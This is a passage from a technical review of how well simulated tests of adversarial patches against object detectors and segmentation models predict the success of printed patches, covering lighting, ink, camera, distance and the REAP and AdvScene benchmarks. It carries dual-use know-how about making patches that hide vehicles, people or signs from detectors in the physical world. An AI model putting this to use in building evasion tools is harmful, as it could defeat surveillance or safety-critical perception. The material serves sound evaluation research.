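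All of these results come from pasted patches. Shrestha and colleagues didn't print the patches made from screen colours, whose typical colour was 8 CIEDE2000 units from the nearest printable colour. The comparison is good evidence that a patch maker can often give up unprintable colours with little loss of effectiveness. It doesn't show how much effectiveness a patch full of unprintable colours would lose on paper, and an ordinary pasted test doesn't measure that loss either.

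They also made eleven more patches to find out why printable colours sometimes helped, and tested them on SegFormer-B0. The eight original printable colours had a success rate of 15.1%. Making them 1.5 or 2 times as vivid hardly changed this (14.6% and 14.2%), but halving their vividness reduced it to 10.3%. The success rate showed no trend as the number of colours varied between 3 and 32. The largest difference came from three sets of colours with randomly chosen hues that closely matched the printable set in number, lightness and vividness. Their success rates were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

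Each of these patches comes from a single run, so only the large differences are meaningful. Those differences are large enough to make a printer's loss of colourfulness a poor predictor of how much printing will weaken an attack. Two printers that dull colours equally could affect the same patch quite differently if one shifts the patch's reds and the other its greens.

The decal that was later printed had to have a smooth pattern and resemble an ordinary cargo marking, as well as use printable colours. A patch without any of these restrictions succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 26.5% of the simulated images, compared with 12.7% for the printable decal, but this gap can't be attributed to the colour restriction alone.

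### No successes in 21 photographs

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal at a small scale and tested it on two die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from proportionally closer fills as many pixels as a real car seen from a drone. They photographed the models indoors and on a driveway under three kinds of lighting, taking 24 pairs of pictures, one with the decal and one without. The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in both pictures in each of the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights.

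The 13.3% for this test is an upper limit on the decal's success rate, not a measured rate. If the decal's true success rate is *p* and the photographs are independent, the probability that all 21 attacks fail is (1 − *p*)²¹.

| True success rate | Probability of no success in 21 photographs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 12.1% | 6.7% |
| 13.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.9% |

The limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. A decal that worked 20% of the time would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so the photographs rule out that rate, but not the simulated 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues therefore say that their data do not establish a gap between simulation and print. The limit is close to the simulated rate by coincidence, because it depends on the number of photographs. Ten photographs without a success would have given a limit of 26%, and 100 would have given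 3%.

The count excludes one success, in which the detector's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356, because the camera was closer than any simulated height. Including both usable pairs from that position would make the result one success in 23 and raise the limit to about 19%. Leaving them out was reasonable, since the limit applies only to the simulated heights.

The scores show little evidence that the decal weakened detection without hiding the vehicle. It lowered the detector's confidence by 0.024 on average, but nearly all of that came from one of the seven camera poses. The median drop was 0.0007.

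It isn't clear which simulated result the 12.1% refers to. Over all viewing angles, the simulated decal defeated RetinaNet in 5.1% of the images, and an unoptimised marking of the same size did so in 3.4%. If 5.1% is the fairer comparison, a third of such sessions would produce no successes even if printing did not weaken the decal at all. In simulation, the decal had a much stronger effect on the models that label every pixel, but there was no printed result for SegFormer-B0 because it outlined the bare model vehicles well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs.

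Shrestha and colleagues warn against using their limit for full-sized vehicles outdoors. A toy car has different paint and reflections, and the pictures contain no haze or camera motion. They estimate that a useful test would need around 100 pairs from a fixed camera position. Even then, a lower rate in print could be due to the simulator, the printer or the toy cars. They could rule out the simulator and the toy cars by making matched pairs, with the decal pasted into the clean photographs they already have.

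## Which of the other missing steps does the damage

Researchers who found that patches weaken in print have blamed the printer, the camera, the size of the patch in the picture and the light. Each explanation has some evidence, but most of the tests changed several steps at once. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, write that their data cannot separate the effects of the printer and its material from those of the simulator's lighting or the indoor toy cars. The most systematic attempt to vary one condition at a time is *Breaking the Illusion*, by Schack, Petrovic and Saukh.

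### One indoor scene, changed physically and digitally

In a room with a colour-changing lamp, Schack and colleagues set up a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed two patches on ordinary paper. The "global" patch sits beside the objects and is meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting any of them. The "local" patch covers part of one object and is meant to hide that object from YOLOv5.

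They rotated and resized both patches and varied the brightness and colour of the light. For the global patch, they also simulated each change in software, with the patch pasted into a photograph of the same scene. They measured the global patch's effect by mAP but plotted most of the results without listing the values, so the exact losses are hard to state.

Rotation and size had similar effects in the printed and pasted tests. In both, the global patch kept working when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera. It stopped working in both when turned more than 20 degrees around the line of sight, like a crooked picture, even though its optimisation had included random rotations. Larger patches did better in both tests.

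The pasted patch was stronger than the printed one. The difference could come from the ink, the room light, the camera or the unnatural edge of a pasted patch. It can't come from scenery or size, because the scene was the same and the rotation tests used matching sizes.

These results suggest that software can predict fairly well how far a patch can turn before it fails. But they come from one indoor scene, which is not enough evidence to treat geometry as solved, and Yuan and Zhang still list viewpoint among the conditions that make physical attacks difficult.

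### Bright light

Schack and colleagues tested brightness by locking the camera's exposure and raising the light from 4 to 61 lux. The printed global patch worked in dim light. In bright light, parts of the image reached the maximum pixel value (clipping), and the patch stopped working, with YOLOv3's mAP rising to its level without a patch. The pasted patch, brightened in software over a matching range, worked equally well at every brightness level.

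One possible reason is that printing had dulled the patch's colours, and the lamp then washed them out enough to disable it. Pure red in a patch file is (255, 0, 0), and software that brightens a picture by multiplying its pixel values leaves that colour unchanged. A print of the same red might reflect 60% of the red light and 10% of the green and blue, which gives (203, 89, 89) in a normal photograph. With four times as much light, the camera records (255, 170, 170), a pale pink. With ten times as much, it records white.

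Another of their results counts against that explanation. When they pasted in a simple imitation of the printed patch, it worked about as well as the original file in the same position. But they don't describe how they made the imitation, so it is unclear whether it had the colours of the print.

The printed local patch mostly behaved the opposite way. These are YOLOv5's average confidence scores for four of the patched objects, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

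| Light | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

More light made the patch much better at hiding the person and much worse at hiding the racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that fewer bright spots may have clipped in the local patch, but they say the differences need further testing. They give no scores for the bare objects at each light level, so some of the change may have come from washed-out objects being harder to detect. They report no pasted results for the local patch.

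The finding that bright light disables a printed patch but not a pasted one comes from one patch, with the exposure locked. A camera with automatic exposure would have darkened the picture and probably avoided most of the clipping. The printed roof patches that Du and colleagues filmed on a street worked well in both sun and shade.

### What the 64% means

*Breaking the Illusion* reports in its abstract "up to a 64% discrepancy in patch performance" between the physical and digital tests. This figure comes from a single setting of the coloured lamp. At that setting, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 with the printed patch in the lamp-lit scene and 0.14 with the patch pasted into a photograph recoloured in software to imitate the lamp. The difference of 0.26 is 65% of 0.40, and rounding could account for the remaining percentage point.

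The 64% is therefore neither an average loss nor the share of the patch's effect that disappeared in print. Calculating that share requires the mAP of the lamp-lit scene without a patch, which Schack and colleagues do not give. If that mAP was 0.50, the printed patch lowered it by 0.10 and the pasted one by 0.36, so the printed patch's drop was 28% of the pasted one's. If it was 0.90, the drops were 0.50 and 0.76, and the figure was 66%.

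The quality of the colour matching matters too. Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose four settings (brightness, contrast, hue and saturation) that would make a photograph taken in natural light look like the lamp-lit scene. They used 23 of their 28 pictures for training, four for validation and one for testing. A single test picture is very little evidence of how well the network handles a new colour of light.

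The network's average squared error was 0.53. The pixels had been rescaled so that guessing the average colour everywhere would give an error of about 1. If the error was measured on that scale, the adjusted pictures missed roughly half of the variation in the real ones.

More training pictures might not have helped much, because those four settings cannot reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp. Blue light turns a white wall blue, but changing the hue of a photograph leaves white unchanged, since white has no hue. Blue light also makes red ink look almost black, while a hue change turns red into another vivid colour. The pasted patch may therefore have kept colour contrasts that the lamp removed from the printed one. The 64% reflects this poor imitation as well as any effect of ink and camera.

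Schack and colleagues note that the lamp affected brightness as well as hue. With the hue set to 42 degrees on the colour wheel, confidence with the local patch was 0.60 for the person and 0.35 for the bottle. At 43 degrees, the scores were 0.31 and zero. One degree of hue is barely visible, so something else must have differed between the two measurements, probably the brightness.

### Folds and things in front of the patch

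Wu and colleagues tested crumpling most directly. They crumpled paper copies of their YOLOv2 patch to two different degrees, laid them on their paper dolls and compared them with a flat copy. They used only 20 dolls and give the results only in a chart, so the test can't be used to estimate reliably how much crumpling weakens the patch.

Their shirt results don't give that number either, because the material, the size of the pattern and the area it covers also differ between a poster and a shirt. Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector FCOS resisted shirts better than posters because shirts look more like the clothes in its training pictures. If so, folds may have little to do with the difference. The digital and printed results for DAP, the patch that Guesmi and others designed with simulated creases, come from different detectors, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of folds.

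These experiments offer no usable measurement of how objects in front of the patch affect it. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Schack and colleagues covered part of a patch to test how much of it must be visible to affect a detector. Hartnett and colleagues' desert footage had trees and dust between the drone and the Jeep, but it also had glare and very small patches, so the effect of a branch alone can't be isolated. A tester could measure this effect easily by taping a strip of card across a quarter of the printed patch and pasting a picture of the same strip over the digital patch.

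### Blur, noise and the camera

Cheng and colleagues came closest to comparing the causes of the blur and colour shift that appear with distance. They built a simulator with separate parts for haze, camera blur and camera filters, and compared its output with their photographs of distant prints. The average error was 0.11 with all three parts, 0.12 without the filters, 0.13 without the filters or blur, and 0.14 with none of the three.

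By this measure, the three effects matter about equally, and most of the error remains with all of them included. But the filter settings came from photographs of prints, so that part of the simulator may also capture some of the ink's effect. The error is also measured in pixels, which is a poor guide to its effect on the detector. A patch optimised with the full simulator had nearly the same success rate in simulation and in print, so the remaining error can't have mattered much for that patch.

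Schack and colleagues tested blur in software by removing fine detail from the whole picture. Once they had removed enough, YOLOv3 did equally well with and without the patch. They also reduced the number of colours in the picture, to as few as two, and the imitation of the printed patch behaved almost exactly like the original file. Both tests give useful evidence about what the pattern needs to work, but neither involved a real lens or printer.

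To measure noise, Biton and colleagues counted the pixels that changed between photographs of an unchanged scene, but they didn't report how much the detector's scores changed. Schack and colleagues recorded confidence scores for a picture of a person, which averaged 0.704 (standard deviation 0.029) without a patch and 0.192 (standard deviation 0.168) with the local patch. If they calculated these figures over the frames of a video, the patched scores would be consistent with a detection box that appeared in a little over half of the frames, with a confidence of about 0.34, and vanished in the rest. This hints that small random changes may matter little until a patch brings the score close to the detection threshold, where they can determine whether the detector finds the person.

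The evidence about compression is thin. The JPEG test by Wei and colleagues gave mixed results for printed patches, and the camera may already have compressed the photographs. Their six-camera test isolates the camera's effect much better, because the print, the person and the scene stayed the same. The Thys-style patch worked with some cameras and failed with others, although the test doesn't show whether the lens, the sensor or the software is responsible.

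For another of their patches, T-SEA, which is meant to hide people, some of the apparent loss from printing may come from a difference in scoring. T-SEA succeeded 44.5% of the time when pasted into stock photographs, but in only one of 120 photographs when printed. Wei and colleagues explain that T-SEA makes the detector draw several boxes, and that in the printed test they counted the attack as a failure even if a box covered only half of the person. In the pasted test, a box counted as a detection only if its overlap with the true box was at least 60% of the total area the two boxes covered, and a box around half a body falls short of that. The scenes also differed between the two tests.

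### Why the explanations need not conflict

The table lists the main proposed causes and the comparison behind each of them.

| Proposed cause | Proposed by | What they compared | What the comparison can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* | Image files and phone photographs of their prints | Ink, room light, phone camera and cropping |
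| Imaging process | Wu and colleagues | Pasted patches, paper dolls and posters | Ink, camera and the edges of the patch |
| Printed colours and camera noise | Biton and colleagues | Files with photographs of prints, and successive photographs of one scene | Which pixel changes affect the detector |
| Size in the picture | Hartnett and colleagues | One pasted patch at different sizes | Loss of fine detail and the smaller area covered |
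| Light | Schack and colleagues | A printed patch under different light, and software imitations | Light, printed colours and errors in the imitation |
| Camera | Wei and colleagues | One printed patch and six cameras | Lens, sensor, processing and compression |

The patterns also differ. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* used faint noise over whole pictures, and Kurakin and colleagues had already suggested that printing and photographing destroy subtle changes most easily. A bold patch may survive a printer that ruins faint noise. The desert patches were not limited to faint changes, but the vehicle's size in the picture varied a lot in those tests, so size had more chance to matter. Printing can therefore be the main problem for one attack and size for another.

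Even with a single patch, the step blamed for weakening it can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose a detector reports a person when the score is at least 0.50, and a person scores 0.90 without a patch and 0.30 with a pasted patch. Suppose the dull colours of the print then raise the score by 0.12 and the camera raises it by another 0.12.

| Steps included | Score | Does the patch hide the person? |
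|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | Yes |
| Ink only | 0.42 | Yes |
| Camera only | 0.42 | Yes |
| Ink and camera | 0.54 | No |

The ink and the camera contribute equally to the damage, but the success rate falls only once both are included. A team that adds them one at a time will therefore blame whichever it added second, even though its measurements are correct. Reporting the scores as well as the success rates would show that both steps contribute equally.

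### Making one more step real at a time

A tester can separate many of these causes by starting with a pasted patch and replacing one simulated step at a time with its physical equivalent. The camera stays on a tripod with its settings locked, and every stage includes a control patch.

1. Paste the patch into a photograph of the bare scene, at the exact size and position the print will have. Shrinking a patch by about a tenth can be enough to disable it, so a mismatch here could spoil every later comparison.
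2. Put a matt screen of the same size in that position, show the patch on it and photograph it. Adjust the screen until its white matches a sheet of white paper beside it.
3. Replace the screen with a print mounted on stiff board, and photograph that.
4. Take the print off the board, fix it to the object itself, such as a shirt or a curved car door, and photograph it again.
5. Leave the print where it is and change the light. At each light level, also photograph the bare object and paste the patch into that new photograph.

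Each comparison narrows down the cause, but some steps still change together.

| Comparison | What it measures | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted and screen | Recording the patch with a real camera | Lens, noise, processing and compression, plus the real edges and the screen's own colours and pixel grid |
| Screen and flat print | Ink and paper | Colour changes, gloss, and the switch from a surface that emits light to one that reflects it |
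| Flat print and print on the object | Bending and attachment | Folds, the shadows they cast, small shifts in position, and parts of the patch hidden from view |
| One light level and another | The effect of light on this print | Brightness, colour and direction of the light, and how the ink and the camera respond to them |

The tester can split some of these mixtures further. If the tester measures the colours of the print and shows those on the screen, the change from the original screen image is due to the printed colours, and most of the remaining difference between screen and print is due to the paper and how it reflects light. Many cameras can save raw sensor data, which the tester can convert into pictures with and without sharpening or compression. Averaging 16 photographs of an unchanged scene cuts random noise to about a quarter, so comparing the average with single photographs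 shows how much the noise matters.

The order problem applies here too, because this sequence adds the camera's effects before the ink's. The tester can add the ink's effects first by pasting a patch with the print's measured colours into the original photograph. If the ink seems to matter much more in one order than in the other, the two steps interact, and the tester should report both results.

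In an invented example of 100 scenes, after subtracting the control, the pattern hides 70 objects when pasted, 62 on the screen, 40 as a flat print, 35 on the object and 15 in bright light. The largest losses are 22 objects from the screen to the flat print and 20 when the light changes. For a test in normal light, ink and paper would be the first things to investigate.

Steps with smaller effects are harder to measure, even with 100 scenes. If moving from the screen to the flat print makes the patch fail in 27 of those scenes and start working in five others, the net loss of 22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 32, assuming the control's results don't change. If fixing the print to the object makes the patch fail in 11 scenes and start working in six, the net loss of five has an interval of about −3 to 13, so it would be unclear whether the folds did any harm.

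Even with one adversarial patch, one control and a single change of light, the full sequence requires 800 photographs of patches for 100 scenes, plus those of the bare scenes. A tester with less time can begin with the pasted patch and the print on the object. If the results are close, the steps between them probably did little harm overall, although two errors could cancel out. If the results are far apart, the flat print is the best stage to add next, because it shows whether most of the loss comes before or after the patch is put on the object.

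## Making a pasted test closer to a printed one

Testers who know which missing step weakens a patch can often imitate that step in software instead of printing every patch. Better pasting can correct a patch's size, angle and brightness, and a 3D reconstruction can show the patch from new camera positions. Researchers have usually checked whether the resulting pictures look right, and less often whether the success rates match those of real prints.

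### Fitting a patch to each road sign

REAP, a road sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. The signs are real, but software adds every patch. Yuan and Zhang list REAP among benchmarks of real captures, alongside APRICOT, which uses printed patches, although they correctly describe REAP as patch insertion in their appendix.

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a public dataset that marks which pixels belong to each sign. For every sign, REAP's software works out how a patch would look on it:

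1. **Outline.** It traces the edge of the marked area and fills in any dents, which come from labelling errors or from objects in front of the sign.
2. **Shape.** It fits an ellipse or, if that fits badly, a polygon. It compares the shape with the output of a separate sign classifier and flags any mismatch for a person to inspect.
3. **Pose.** It picks four known points, such as corners of an octagon, and computes the perspective warp that moves a flat drawing of the sign onto them. Triangles have only three corners, so they get a simpler warp that keeps parallel edges parallel.
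4. **Size.** It gives each type of sign one standard size from US guidelines, so a tester can specify the patch in inches.
5. **Light.** It measures how dark and how bright the sign is in the photograph and adjusts the patch to the same range.

People then checked all the annotations and corrected the errors. The main version has 100 sign classes, and a simpler one, REAP-S, sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size.

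To match the lighting, the software changes each patch value *v* to *αv + β*, where *β* is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and *α* is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1. If those percentiles are 40 and 150 on the 0–255 scale, patch areas with values of 200 and 50 become about 126 and 62, so the difference shrinks from 150 to about 65.

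The adjustment applies the same two numbers to red, green and blue, so it can't reproduce yellow evening light or the way a printer dulls particular colours. It may also fail on a mostly white sign with thin black lettering, because both percentiles would fall on white and the published formula would leave the patch with almost no contrast. The attack would then look too weak, whereas leaving out the light adjustment usually makes it look too strong.

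The assumed sign sizes also cause errors. Hingun and colleagues treat every stop sign as 36 inches wide, although real ones can be 24 or 48 inches. If the sign in the photograph is 24 inches wide, REAP draws a 10-inch patch at less than half its proper area.

### What realistic rendering did to the success rates

For comparison, Hingun and colleagues ran the kind of simple test common in earlier papers. They took one drawn image of each type of sign, put a patch on it, rotated the image by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random place in a street photograph. They set the detection thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. These are the success rates for three detectors on REAP-S.

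| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, REAP-S | Two large patches, drawn signs | Two large patches, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the two large patches measure 10 by 20 inches each. Realistic rendering roughly halved the small patch's success rate but had much less effect on the large pair. The results include no control patch, which matters most for the large pair. The pair's total area is nearly that of the smallest rectangular signs, which measure 18 by 24 inches, so two plain white sheets would probably hide those signs too.

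The simple test also ranked some signs in the wrong order. Against Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 84.8% of large rectangles and 50.8% of medium ones when the signs were drawn, but on 10.2% and 34.0% when they were photographed. The simple test's results also depend on arbitrary settings. Changing only the range of rotation moved the success rate by as much as 20 to 40 percentage points for many types of sign.

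These gaps don't come from rendering alone, because Hingun and colleagues made a separate set of patches for each test. A cleaner comparison uses detectors they trained to resist patches. Patches made on drawn signs fooled the hardened Faster R-CNN on 43.9% of drawn signs, but patches made the same way fooled it on only 2.7% of photographed ones. For the hardened YOLOF, the rate fell from 73.4% to 12.2%.

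They removed one correction at a time to find out which mattered. Without the light adjustment, the small patch's success rate rose by about 14 percentage points against Faster R-CNN and 23 against YOLOF. These increases are a little under half of the gap between the drawn and photographed signs. Replacing the perspective warp with simple moving and resizing had much less effect, lowering Faster R-CNN's mAP from 53.2% to 49.9%, while removing the light adjustment lowered it to 39.3%.

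### A check of the pixels but not of the attack

Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a real patch, which gave 44 pairs. They then rendered the patch onto each photograph of a bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch.

The average error in the position of the corners was 1.72 (presumably in pixels, though they don't give the unit) with simple moving and resizing, 1.35 with the warp that keeps edges parallel and 1.13 with the full perspective warp. The best light adjustment left an average pixel error of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 levels out of 255. That figure excludes mistakes in position because they marked the patch's corners by hand. They chose the 20th and 80th percentiles because these gave the lowest error on the same 44 pairs, so the error on new photographs might be slightly higher.

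A low pixel error is weak evidence that a pasted test gives the right success rate. Hingun and colleagues tested two other light adjustments with almost equal errors, 0.117 and 0.118, but Faster R-CNN's mAP was 49.0% with one and 52.3% with the other. For YOLOF, using the 30th and 70th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th raised mAP from 47.4% to 50.4%.

REAP reports no detector results for the 44 pairs. Running the detectors on the real and rendered patches would have shown directly whether both kinds of patch succeeded equally often. REAP is good evidence that simple pasting exaggerates how effective patches are on road signs, but without that comparison, its own success rates could still be too high or too low for printed patches.

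### A scene rebuilt from photographs

REAP can show a sign only from the original camera's position. With AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene from many positions, rebuild it in 3D and add the patch to the reconstruction. They can then view the patch from positions where nobody took a photograph.

The reconstruction uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. To draw the scene from a new viewpoint, software projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends those that overlap.

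Adding a patch to the scene is hard because the attacker has normally designed it in a single picture. Yuan and Zhang start from that picture and recolour the blobs on the object's surface to match it. These blobs are too coarse for the patch's fine pattern, so the software adds many new ones. When they kept the new blobs from adjusting to the picture, the average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. The software also keeps the rest of the scene unchanged and holds the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the object's surface. Without the plane, it could match the original picture with a patch that floated in front of the object, which would look wrong from any other viewpoint.

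The patch's colours come from the digital picture, not from a print. The reconstruction includes only the light and shadow present when the scene was photographed. Yuan and Zhang list changes in light, shadows, printing faults and reflective surfaces among the things AdvScene leaves out. *R-PGA* uses a version of the same technique that can relight a scene, but to design camouflage rather than to test a fixed patch.

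### What 99.30% agreement means

Yuan and Zhang compared AdvScene with their photographs of printed patches on seven objects, each in its own scene, using about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. They also made a flat-pasted version by transforming the patch for that view and placing it on a rendering of the scene without the patch. An attack counted as successful if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

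Agreement here is 100% minus the difference between the overall simulated and printed success rates. AdvScene's patches succeeded in 45.96% of the renderings and, when printed, in 45.26% of the photographs, so agreement is 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for flat pasting.

Both numbers are less impressive than they seem. Tossing a coin for every photograph and counting heads as a success would give an expected success rate of 50% and an agreement of 95.26%. That agreement is higher than flat pasting's, even though a coin toss uses no information about the patch.

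The results by distance and viewing angle are much more informative.

| Distance | Angle | Printed | Flat pasting | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
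| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |

In close views from the side, flat pasting predicted that the patch would work in three photographs out of five, but the print almost never worked. Flat pasting also greatly overestimated the success rate in one other row and underestimated it in the remaining six. These overestimates and underestimates largely cancel when Yuan and Zhang average over all the photographs. Weighting each row equally, the average absolute error is 19 percentage points for flat pasting and 6 for AdvScene.

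Close views from the side are difficult because of geometry. A flat patch turned by 60 degrees looks half as wide as it does from the front, and at 75 degrees about a quarter as wide. If the software doesn't narrow the patch, the pasted patch covers two to four times as much of the picture as the print would. At close range, the patch also tapers. When a patch 20 cm wide is turned by 60 degrees, its near edge looks about 42% taller than its far edge from half a metre away, but only about 4% taller from five metres.

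This may be why the perspective warp mattered so little in REAP. Most road signs in street photographs are many metres away, and a simple warp is nearly right at that distance. Perspective is a bigger concern for a patch on a nearby laptop than for one on a distant stop sign.

Yuan and Zhang blame the failure of flat pasting on the patch still looking as if it faced the camera. That can't be the whole explanation, because the printed patches had their highest success rate, 66.89%, at similar angles but one to three metres away. The two rows may contain different objects, since a few of the seven scenes could have supplied most of the photographs in either. A correct perspective warp also shouldn't leave a patch looking as if it faced the camera, so their flat pasting may be cruder than REAP's. Nobody has tested REAP's method on these scenes.

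Beyond three metres, AdvScene was less accurate than flat pasting. It overestimated the printed patch by 17 and 15 percentage points, while flat pasting underestimated it by 11 and 12. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels, so they sensibly rely on AdvScene mainly at near and medium distances.

However, they also use it to test patches against object detectors in 28 driving scenes, where signs are usually much more than three metres away. Their printed test included no detector or driving scene, so it offers little support for those results.

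### Adding distance and the camera

Other repairs imitate what happens between the print and the final image. In the simulator of haze, blur and camera filters that Cheng and colleagues built, the haze model turns a colour *I* into

$$I_d = I e^{-kd} + S\,(1 - e^{-kd})$$

where *d* is the distance, *S* the colour of the sky near the horizon and *k* the strength of the haze. If *e*<sup>−*kd*</sup> is 0.8, a fifth of the patch's contrast is gone and the sky's colour replaces it.

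The simulator has only 15 adjustable numbers, which Cheng and colleagues set using photographs of 45 printed pictures, taken at seven distances over five days. They then tested it on nine other prints, and its average error stayed near 0.11 at every distance. They also trained a separate neural network for each distance on the same photographs, but at long range these networks did no better than shrinking the picture. With so few prints, building known physics into the model worked better than training a network to learn it.

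The simulator was tested on attack success as well as on pixels. The patch designed with it had an average success rate of 73% in simulation and 74% in print, while an older design had 28% in simulation and about 22% in print. The simulator therefore predicted which patch would do better and roughly by how much. However, the comparison covers only two patches, and the simulated and printed tests used different people, places and distances. Photographs with reflections or shadows were also discarded when the simulator was fitted, so it can't be expected to predict how a print behaves in glare.

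Wei and colleagues simulated the camera's processing with a neural network, which they trained on a software model of a camera, not on any of the six real cameras they later used. The middle column gives the range over four simulated camera settings, and the last column gives the average over the six real cameras.

| Patch | Pasted | Pasted, simulated camera | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 8.5–14.9% | 0% |
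| Design of Thys and colleagues | 19.7% | 22.9–38.3% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 44.7–53.0% | 0.8% |
| CAP, made with the simulated camera | 54.4% | 57.4–73.8% | 95.8% |

The simulated camera raised the success rate of every patch, including the random one. This moved the pasted result closer to the printed one for CAP but further from it for the other three. Different scenes and, for T-SEA, stricter scoring in the printed test explain some of the mismatch, so the table can't show that the simulation itself is wrong, but it also gives no reason to trust a pasted result more because it used a simulated camera.

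The same simulation was much more useful for making patches. A version of CAP made without it succeeded in 70.0% of the printed photographs, compared with 95.8% for the full method. A simulator can improve a patch by exposing it to roughly the right kinds of change, even if it poorly predicts how often the patch will work.

### When the extra realism is worth it

The main argument for realistic rendering is scale. Hingun and colleagues can run the whole REAP benchmark in about five hours on one graphics card, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, about eight times as many views per scene as they photographed in their printed test. That many views let them vary the viewing angle, distance and zoom separately, which is very slow with a real camera.

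Some of the reported differences are too large for small rendering errors to explain. A patch optimised without any random changes almost never worked from views other than the one it was made for. Training with changes of angle, position and size greatly widened the range of views from which a patch worked, while training with only blur, noise and compression hardly helped. These results concern geometry, which AdvScene handles well at short range.

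AdvScene is poorly suited to testing how printing affects a patch's colours. Its rendering leaves unprintable colours unchanged, so using them doesn't make a patch less effective in the test. Yuan and Zhang found that changing the weight of the non-printability score (NPS) made little difference, and concluded that the NPS doesn't substantially widen the range of views in which a patch works. Their test could show that restricting the colours does little harm, but not whether it helps in print. Testers can add a colour correction measured for their own printer, but the result then depends on how accurate that correction is.

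There are also few checks against prints compared with the number of simulated results. AdvScene's success rates come from seven scenes and one classifier, and REAP has 44 photographs and does not compare success rates. Realistic rendering is clearly better than pasting a bright, flat square over a shaded sign, but it is safest for comparing patches under conditions where the same simulator has already been checked against prints.

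### What to print anyway

A small set of prints is most useful for testing extreme conditions, where a simulator is most likely to be wrong. A tester can choose two viewing angles, two distances and two kinds of light that span the intended use, giving eight combinations. For a road sign, these might include a near view from the side in full sun and a distant view from the front in shade. Moderate conditions need less testing, although one or two ordinary views help check the equipment.

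Even a very small test should include more than one distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports a printed test in which the detector's AP rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from right next to the patch to nine metres away. Testing at one distance would have missed that. The same test also gives a reason to print patches when comparing defences. A defence called PAD did well on pasted patches, but many others did better than it on printed ones, partly because it mistook people for patches.

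The tester needs 40 matched pairs to cover five placements for each of the eight combinations. If each placement has one photograph of the bare object, one with the printed patch and one with a printed control patch, the total is 120 photographs. The software can make the simulated versions from the photographs of the bare object.

Five placements are enough to expose a large error in a simulator's prediction. If the simulator correctly predicts 60% success, the print has about a 1% chance of failing in all five. Smaller errors take far more placements to detect. A tester would need about 60 independent placements beyond three metres to tell a true rate of 25% from a prediction of 42%, which is roughly AdvScene's error at that distance. Extra shots from the same position add little, as Shrestha and colleagues' 21 pairs from seven camera poses showed.

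A tester who can't cover all eight combinations can render the patch in two ways, such as flat pasting and a 3D reconstruction, and then test a printed patch on the combinations where the predictions differ most. In the close views from the side, one method predicted 60% and the other zero, so a few photographs of a printed patch would have shown which was right.

The tester should publish the simulated and printed results for each combination separately, because a single average can hide errors that cancel out, as in AdvScene's test. If the simulator fails at one extreme, the simplest remedy is to make no claim there without more prints. It is also reasonable to adjust the simulator until it matches, but the check then needs prints that weren't used for the adjustment. Cheng and colleagues set aside nine printed pictures for this check, and a patch tester can set aside a few of the scenes.
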